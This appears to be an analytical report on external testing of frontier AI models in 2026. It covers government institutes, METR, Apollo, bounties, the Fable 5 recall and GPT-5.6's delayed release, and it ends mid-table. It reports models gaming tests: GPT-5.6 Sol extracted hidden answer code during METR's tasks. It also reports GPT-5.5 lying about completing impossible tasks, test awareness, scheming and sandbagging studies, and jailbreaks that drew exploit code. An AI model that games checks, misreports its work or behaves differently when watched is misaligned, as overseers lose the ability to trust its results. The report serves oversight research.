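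Other companies also published late. OpenAI took 22 days to issue a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and xAI released Grok 4 in July but had published no report on it by the end of August. Google's cooperation with UK AISI seems to have improved since then. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that Britain could examine the company's closed models before release. But in this case Google gave the government access too late for a pre-deployment test, and the public learned this only after journalists and politicians pressed for an answer.

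### How testers protect their independence

UK AISI sought no-logging guarantees in 2024, and was reluctant to reveal its full method, in order to protect its tests. A company that kept logs could train its next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The model's score would then no longer show how it handles unfamiliar tasks.

Such secrecy is hard to combine with close collaboration on safeguards, because engineers need to see an attack to repair the weakness behind it. Secrecy suits capability tests better. Safeguard testers could still hold back some of their successful attacks and try them after the repair, to check that it covers more than the examples the developer saw. The drawback is that the developer would not know about those attacks in the meantime.

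Preregistration also offers some protection, because UK AISI decides in advance what kinds of headline claims its report will make, which gives friendly engineers less opportunity to influence how it presents an awkward result. But the institute's account describes no rule on whether a developer may request changes to a finished report or how long it may delay one, and neither do OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers should have a chance to correct errors and remove details that would help attackers, but a fixed deadline would stop them from using that chance to delay bad news.

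In the United States, the government itself has restricted publication. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented President Trump's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI's findings on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped.

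In August the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, revised its scientific integrity policy. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the department dropped commitments to protect data from suppression, delay and alteration. The letter is mainly about economic and census statistics, but the policy covers the department's agencies, which would include NIST and therefore CAISI. The change means that staff who come under pressure have lost a written rule to cite, though it does not show that anyone has altered a test result.

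Opinions differ on the White House's growing role in managing the centre. CNA reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to move the centre's senior staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports critics' fear that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others told the AP that closer ties could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

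OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also supported the centre. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for strengthening it. OpenAI may sincerely think that a technical civilian agency makes the best tester. But CAISI already depends on developers for access, and if it also needed them as political allies, it could lose one of its main defenders by issuing a damaging report about OpenAI.

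### Collin Burns and the movement of staff

Testers need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the developers. Staff also move from government to industry. Willison (2026) notes that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes the company's models for dangerous abilities, once advised the British prime minister Boris Johnson. Shared experience helps the two sides understand each other, but it can also make a tester more sympathetic to a former colleague's excuses.

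In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He lost the post within days. The Washington Post, as summarised in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Burns was still in onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

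The accounts therefore disagree about whether Burns had started the job, and the department did not confirm the reported reason for his removal. There was an ordinary conflict-of-interest argument against him, because he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024 and would have overseen tests of its models. An agency can usually manage such a conflict by having the director sell any shares in the former employer and leave decisions about it to someone else.

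But CAISI tests OpenAI's models as well, and the reported objection was only to Burns's work at Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. Some officials told The Wall Street Journal they thought the dispute was the reason for Burns's removal. That explanation seems more likely than a general concern about testers' ties to developers, which would have applied to OpenAI too.

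Fall also left quickly. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported his resignation in July, after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The administration has not explained why he left, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The technical staff who deal with developers day to day may have continued much as before, but a company also needs a senior official it can call in a crisis. In June, Fall was discussing with Anthropic's executives how to restore access to the company's restricted models, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*.

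Those talks followed a breakdown in relations between Anthropic and the administration. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying that the two sides "just speak in different languages". Anthropic had by then been working with the government's testers for nearly two years, but its good relations with them evidently did not extend to the officials who could restrict its models.

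## What outside testers, researchers and commentators add

Private companies, non-profits, bug bounty hunters and bloggers also look for faults in frontier models and in what developers publish about them. Some have nearly as much access as the government institutes, while others work only from public documents. Like the institutes, they cannot stop a release, but they often examine things the institutes did not. Those who don't need access from a developer can also criticise it freely.

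### Four private red teams and GPT-5.6

From 3 June 2026, four private red-teaming organisations spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6, mainly in search of universal jailbreaks. They used human experts and automated attacks. OpenAI does not name the organisations, but says it has worked with such organisations over many launches, so they already know its rules and safeguards.

The teams attacked a version that behaved like the finished product but gave them much the same view of the safeguards' inner workings as UK AISI had. When an attack worked on several test requests, OpenAI tried it on CyberGym and ExploitBench to see whether it still worked over a long agentic task. OpenAI gave the highest priority to attacks that passed this second test, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will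 spend more and get worse results.

OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything the four private teams found, and UK AISI broke the same safeguards in every round. These can both be true, because a developer can only mitigate faults that someone has found. OpenAI does not say how many jailbreaks the private teams found, how serious they were, or whether UK AISI found the same ones. Long experience with OpenAI's models probably saves the private teams time, but it may also lead them to repeat the kinds of attack that worked before.

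Private testers can also contribute specialist knowledge. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as judging that GPT-5.5 without its safeguards could troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses at above expert level. CAISI found no broad increase over GPT-5, which is compatible with this if GPT-5 was already very capable. But SecureBio's judgement gives readers an idea of what GPT-5.5 could do, which they cannot get from CAISI's finding about how much the model had changed.

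### METR and Apollo Research

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model can complete by itself half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

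| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's outside judgment therefore depended partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

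OpenAI's system card reports the cheating and METR's conclusion but none of the three estimates. It suggests that the behaviour may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. Persistence is a plausible cause, which OpenAI's own experiments also point to. Better instruction following is a stranger explanation, since some of what METR counted as cheating broke the rules of the task. OpenAI does not mention any change in response.

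UK AISI's results make Sol look less unusual than METR's do. In UK AISI's cyber capability tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR found more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but it has not published an evaluation of GPT-5.5. METR also thinks that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A reader who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge how Sol compares with other models.

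METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated fairly openly, and that OpenAI noticed incidents during internal use and told METR about them. METR therefore thought OpenAI would probably notice something worse. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers cannot determine whether a model has learned this by examining it shortly before release. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

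METR is unusually open about the limits of its independence. It tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Both sides informally understood that this review would cover only confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

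Money is a smaller problem. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free access to their models. The page lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and the other three concern Chinese open-weight models. Like government testers, METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models, raw reasoning and internal incidents. Anthropic planned an independent METR review in 2026 of the incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems.

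Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. It found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that this is not clearly an improvement, because the model may recognise tests just as often but mention it less. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability), Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples.

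Apollo's figures are hard to compare across models. In April, according to thezvi, Apollo measured GPT-5.5's rate of test awareness at 22%, about half the figure in the later comparison. Apollo may have used a different version of the model or different tests. It also found in April that GPT-5.5 lied 29% of the time about having completed an impossible programming task, more often than earlier models. OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work on GPT-5.6 gives no new figure for this, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI reduced the lying.

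### What a bounty pays for

A bounty lets a developer pay for results instead of hiring a team. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found one prompt that made the model answer all five biosafety questions. The prompt had to work in a new conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reports that testing ran from 28 April to 27 July and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

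On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. After 27 July, only GPT-5.6 remained in scope. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the original prize.

Participants cannot tell the public either, because they must sign an NDA. The April terms covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications with OpenAI. Keeping a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret makes sense, but the terms also barred participants from saying publicly that they thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a report or left a fault unfixed for months.

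Anthropic wrote in 2025 that public bounties produce many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams find complex, subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. This division of work is sensible because a company could never hire everyone who might think of an unusual way to fool its model. OpenAI's scheme offers only some of the variety of a public bounty because it accepts participants by invitation or application. Its five fixed questions make success easier to measure than an open request for faults would, but they give participants little reason to look for other faults.

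### Estimating the faults nobody found

When testers work separately, the overlap between the faults they find can help a developer estimate how many remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by catching some, marking and releasing them, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

In an invented example, one team finds 12 faults in a safeguard and another finds 10. Four faults appear on both lists. The second team therefore found 4 of the first team's 12, or one third. If it also found one third of all the faults in the system, its 10 faults imply a total of 30:

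12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different faults, which leaves an estimated 12 undiscovered. A developer that fixed everything on both lists could truthfully say it had mitigated every finding, even though an estimated two fifths of the faults would remain.

The calculation assumes that neither team's results influence the other's, that each team is equally likely to find any of the faults, that the system stays the same, and that people can tell when two reports describe the same fault. Tests of AI safeguards often violate all four assumptions.

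Faults are rarely equally easy to find, and this can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the system has 100 faults, 10 easy to find and 90 hard. Each team finds six of the easy ones. The first team also finds six hard ones, and the second finds four. If they search independently, both teams will find just under four of the same faults on average, nearly all of them easy. These results are almost the same as before, so the formula again gives a total of about 30, which implies that about 12 faults remain unfound when the actual number is about 82.

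Teams that use the same tools or learned from the same colleagues will also find too many of the same faults. If they divide the work, for example by sending one team to biology and the other to cybersecurity, they will find too few of the same faults and the estimate will be too high. Chance also affects the estimate a lot when the counts are small. With three shared faults instead of four, the estimate of unfound faults rises from 12 to 21, and with five it falls to 7.

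Jailbreaks are hard to count because a single weakness may allow thousands of differently worded attacks, which an engineer can call one fault or many. In the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI also repaired the system while the teams were still attacking it, so a later team might have missed a fault because OpenAI had already fixed it.

The method would still give a useful warning if two strong teams attacked the same fixed version and found almost none of the same faults, because they had probably covered only a small part of the system. A developer has to keep duplicate reports to measure this overlap, but a bounty that pays only the first finder gives others little reason to submit them.

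### What commentators do with system cards

Few customers will read an 80-page system card, and fewer will compare it with the previous one, as Mowshowitz does for most major releases. In his review of the GPT-5.5 card, he noticed that resistance to one kind of prompt injection fell from 99.8% to 96.3%. He also pointed out that OpenAI compared the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro with ordinary GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which made it hard to see how much the Pro model had improved.

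His comment on UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak was more useful than OpenAI's statement that it had updated the safeguards. He argued that once OpenAI fixed what the institute had found, an equally skilled team would probably need only a little more than six hours to break the system again. He would have expected roughly the results UK AISI got on GPT-5.6. He did not think GPT-5.5 posed major new risks, but he doubted that OpenAI's tests would have found an unusual dangerous ability or a serious alignment problem.

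Other commentators mainly help findings reach more people. In *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, Willison (2026) told his readers, many of them programmers, in one sentence that UK AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Transformer used UK AISI's failed retest, which OpenAI had described in a few lines, to argue about who should control releases.

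Transformer also emphasised different parts of the GPT-6 Astra card than OpenAI did. OpenAI presented Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, and listed its reduced monitorability (how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching the model) fifth among seven safety points. Transformer led with the model's dangerous cyber skills and the difficulty of understanding and controlling it. It also warned that Astra might behave well in tests because it recognised them. OpenAI had disclosed most of this, but a reader who saw only the launch publicity might have missed it.

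Commentators cannot check claims that depend on a developer's private data. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.5 would produce prohibited content in real use. In the GPT-5.6 card, it wrote that later changes to its method made a fair check of those forecasts infeasible. Outsiders can point out that the check is missing, but they cannot do it themselves because only OpenAI has the necessary conversations.

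### When criticism changed a document

The clearest case from 2026 is a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill, which Anthropic had been discussing with congressional staff and Politico published in October. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian-language report, the draft set no common licensing standard for evaluators and let developers pay those who evaluated their models. The government would have to go to court to block a model, and could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and immediate risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

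AI safety specialists and legislators objected that the draft was too weak. On 18 October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise it, and promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and propose requirements for independent evaluators, including measures to stop developers from shopping for the most lenient one. This is good evidence that public criticism can influence a developer, although Anthropic had not yet published a final version. It is weaker evidence that test results can do the same, since rewriting a proposal is a much smaller burden than delaying a model.

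OpenAI's revision of the Astra card relates more directly to testing. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of what its alignment tests could not show. It told readers that seeing no failures in the tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings, and that they should weigh the results alongside Astra's awareness of tests. It also explained which tests it had built after training. These changes address much the same doubts that Transformer and others had raised. The timing suggests that critics may have prompted the changes, but OpenAI does not say so.

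Another complaint about the same card had no visible effect. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said OpenAI gave "barely any details" about its internal test of hallucinations and did not state the number of test items. The card's change log has entries up to 29 September but contains no reference to that test.

In June, Anthropic had also backed away from a policy that had reportedly "sabotaged" researchers' work (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). Developers do respond to outsiders, but in these cases public criticism alone did not lead any developer to withdraw or delay a model.

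### Inspect and the tests that stay closed

Outsiders can check a result more thoroughly if they can run the test themselves. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Because these parts are separate, a researcher can run the same tasks on another company's model, give an agent better tools, or replace a scoring rule that seems wrong.

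Inspect also logs each run, including the model's messages, tool use and score. If the tester shares the log, others can look for cheating or broken tasks without paying to rerun the test. Such checks matter for results like METR's, where a change in the scoring rule raised the result from 11 hours to more than 270.

Outsiders who use the software still lack the institute's access to models. A university researcher with an ordinary account can test only the product with its safeguards on, and the developer may have changed the product since the institute's test. A different score would therefore not prove that the institute made a mistake.

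Testers keep many of their tasks private as well. Mowshowitz wanted the leading developers to run all of one another's tests, which would make their models easier to compare. A reader replied that the more organisations handle a test, the more likely it is to leak into the training data for the next model. In biology, the test itself may be dangerous, because a realistic task can describe a way to make a weapon.

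OpenAI has written four scenarios that it will not publish because they involve new kinds of biological threat. It showed them to a few trusted outsiders and used the scenarios to develop six substitute tasks for testing its safeguards. In early tests, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red teamers wrote for those tasks. The public cannot judge whether the tasks were realistic or the prompts difficult, so the value of that figure depends on the few outsiders who have seen the scenarios and how freely they can speak about them.

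## What happened when governments restricted releases

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale and asked OpenAI to delay the general release of a new one. Both companies complied, and both models were widely available by 9 July. These cases are the best available evidence on whether developers respond more to government pressure than to reports of test results, although neither case began with a published government test.

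### Fable 5, from launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

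On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its letter, the department did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but at that point they had given the company only verbal evidence.

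The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, which the model's safeguards should have prevented. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

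On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before going offline for nineteen. The government therefore restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5. That order would make sense if officials cared more about who had the model's abilities than about the jailbreak, since Mythos 5 users would have little need for it.

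It is still unclear whose judgement the directive was based on. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Kessler would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said another part of the department handled assessments and pointed to CAISI.

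No CAISI assessment of the jailbreak from before 12 June is public. Anthropic had gone ahead with the launch after government testers examined the safeguards. A private company's report then led to government restrictions within three days, whereas months of official testing had never led to restrictions on any model. Kessler added that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

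### An export control used as an off switch

No American statute lets an agency recall an AI model because its safeguards are weak, so the Commerce Department used export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the directive was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

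The department cited two provisions, and neither fits well. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by people in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the directive covered nearly all foreigners and did not specify what military-intelligence use the models would serve. The second permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A frontier model could fit that description, but the provision does not settle whether a customer who uses one over the internet has received an export.

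U.S. rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. But someone who uses Fable 5 gets answers to prompts and never sees the model's weights or source code. The export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

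The government's most plausible reply is that users can extract the technology by *distillation*, which means training another model on a huge number of the first model's answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to the essay, the argument is weak because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, with difficulty, from its machine-readable version, which the rules expressly exclude from deemed exports.

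The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June on similar grounds. Anthropic had complied and negotiated, so the directive took effect whether or not it would have survived in court. A developer with less to gain from good relations with the government might choose differently.

An export control is also an odd way to reduce misuse, because it restricts access only for foreigners. The control on Fable 5 cut off everyone only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. A developer that could check nationality could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to use the jailbreak to commit crimes.

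### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise and block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the classifier's success rate against the reported technique at over 99%.

Anthropic also admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This follows from the design of Fable 5's safeguards, which block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. If a classifier misjudges a request slightly, it will then usually let through one from this margin rather than a dangerous one. Anthropic had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says that Amazon's jailbreak reached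 only this margin.

To support that claim, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the jailbreak technique would give them nothing new, because the researchers who used it to find a few easy flaws might have found harder ones if they had kept going.

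The government got Anthropic to make a repair aimed at the one jailbreak technique officials had seen. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it redesigned the safeguards, and it had little time to do so. The repair mattered if the government was right about the jailbreak, but if Anthropic is right, the repair made the model more annoying to use and very little safer.

The directive led to a government test of the repaired system before it went back on sale, which UK AISI had not managed with GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The praise for the old safeguards is surprising, because the same government had just forced the model offline. CAISI has not published its own account, so outsiders do not know whether its staff looked for new jailbreaks or mainly checked the reported one. Techopedia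 reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards and judged them strong.

The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a way of grading jailbreaks, with Amazon among its partners. The draft scale has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already easy to get.
- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks for which it works.
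- *Ease of weaponisation* depends on how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

Such a scale would not by itself have settled the argument over Amazon's jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. But Anthropic's description also suggests that the technique took little skill, which could raise the score on the third, and officials may have feared that other people would soon find it. The two sides could have agreed on all four scores and still disagreed about whether they justified a recall.

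Anthropic also made broader promises. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated US agencies earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them. When it builds a new safeguard in response to a serious jailbreak, it will share the safeguard so the government can test it independently. It will also supply computing power for government testing. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly recorded further commitments, including that Anthropic would collaborate with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity.

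The promise to share repaired safeguards could matter more than the new classifier because it would make retests routine, but it benefits only the American government.

### GPT-5.6 and the request that worked like a licence

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. Officials asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners and to tell the government who was taking part. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the lasting default, saying that such control keeps the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it was cooperating because this seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

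The government never sent OpenAI a directive like the one it sent Anthropic, and it may not have needed to. According to Techopedia, Lutnick reportedly called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval. The same article cites a report by The Information about an internal memo in which OpenAI expected access to be approved one customer at a time. These details are third-hand, but they fit what Kessler told Congress in July. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the government's voluntary process.

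Axios, citing one unnamed source, reported on 7 July that the Commerce Department had approved a wide launch of GPT-5.6. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). OpenAI then announced the release, which took place on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

CAISI ran additional tests during those 13 days, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9*. Neither CAISI nor OpenAI has said what the tests covered or what result would have prevented the model's release. OpenAI also planned to use the preview to find out how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

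It is equally hard to tell what OpenAI changed. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the company had altered the models before the wide release, and OpenAI did not answer Nextgov's questions. The surrounding safeguards probably changed, because part of the private red teams' work fell within the preview. But OpenAI had hired those teams before the government asked for any delay, and UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks up to launch.

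A skilled government team could therefore still break the safeguards after the extra time, though the extra time may have made them somewhat better. The chosen partners also had nearly two weeks to look for weaknesses in their own systems before everyone else had the model, but none of them has published what it found.

GPT-5.6 comes closer than any earlier case to showing that a government changed a planned release because of a model's abilities. OpenAI has acknowledged the government's request and wanted to release the model more broadly, but it has not published the launch date it would otherwise have chosen. Officials did not say that a particular test result led to the request, so the case shows that government pressure can change a release but is not evidence that test scores can.

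### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Fable directive. The order calls for the voluntary scheme of early government access and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The directive to Anthropic rested on export law, so it did not formally contradict the order, but in practice Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell its model.

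The scheme's review period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the model goes to trusted partners. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, or much less if officials finish early, although news reports often describe the scheme as a 30-day review before public release.

The order does not require a fix after a bad result, provide for a retest, or set out what happens if officials and the developer disagree. Officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn everything they found. The order also covers only cyber abilities, not biological weapons.

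The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Developers that take part may be questioned more closely about their training data and red-teaming results. The report suggests Congress might examine how the Fable suspension will affect companies' willingness to comply. Kessler evidently expects the suspension to make them more willing, since a company now risks having its model restricted if it doesn't take part.

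Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing while they worked on the scheme. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as part of a struggle inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, relied on unnamed sources.

CAISI's July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show that any pause was incomplete. Officials may have relaxed the instruction or granted exceptions. Both reports concern Chinese models with downloadable weights, so the instruction may instead apply only to American developers. Of these possibilities, that would most limit what can be learned about how developers respond to CAISI, because Chinese developers have not agreed to act on its results.

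The administration finished the framework at the start of August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official did not immediately give details of the measurements or of how the government would report results. Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models. This was not improper, because the order told officials to design the scheme with developers, but it means that a company knew more about the rules than the public did.

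The Financial Times reported around the start of July that the White House might publish its new approach within days. Instead, officials presented the framework to selected companies on 4 August and decided to keep it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies did not know what it contained. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

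Critics raised concerns about competition and trust. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports a fear that officials could be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends this secrecy. Its columnist thinks that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework mainly gives the government early warning of what is coming. Officials would want to keep that knowledge private anyway, since it could help with both cyberattack and defence. This is a good reason to hide test questions and some results, but not to hide how the government chooses which companies get early access or whether a developer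 fixed the problems officials reported.

CBS News reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, and The Information reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director was still withholding documents about it around the start of November. The most visible federal activity since then has concerned a separate AI safety accord, which Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September.

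The accord relies on companies to supervise themselves. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland) reports that it has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord recommends four layers of controls and suggests that turning the recommendations into law later may make sense. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

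At the meeting on 3 December, the companies set themselves deadlines. According to CNA, they will announce by the end of the year how they plan to monitor whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The administration, which six months earlier had switched off a model by secret letter, was now asking companies to hire their own auditors. An auditor might check repairs more regularly than CAISI has, but the developer will choose and pay the auditor.

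### Powers in the European Union and Britain

The European Union has the kind of statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model and require access to the model to evaluate it. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can restrict the model on the European market or order its withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

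The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release. Its advantage over the American arrangement is that once officials find a problem, the Commission can open a formal dialogue with the developer and make the resulting commitments legally binding. Anthropic's promises of 30 June, by contrast, appeared in a blog post, and the public has no way to check whether the company is keeping them.

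These enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to show how developers respond to them. The European process will almost certainly be slower than a letter that takes effect at once. A law can also influence companies before anyone uses it, if they prepare their tests and records with an inspection in mind, but this would be hard to see from outside.

Britain lacks Europe's regulatory powers and has no tool like the American letter. eWeek reported in 2026 that the government was considering a law requiring testing before release, but UK AISI still depended on voluntary access in December. British customers lost access to Fable 5 in June because of one American decision and regained it because of another, and the British government had no formal say in either.

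### What the pressure changed

GPT-5.5 is the most useful comparison. OpenAI released it in April after UK AISI had bypassed its safeguards and failed to verify the fix.

| | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
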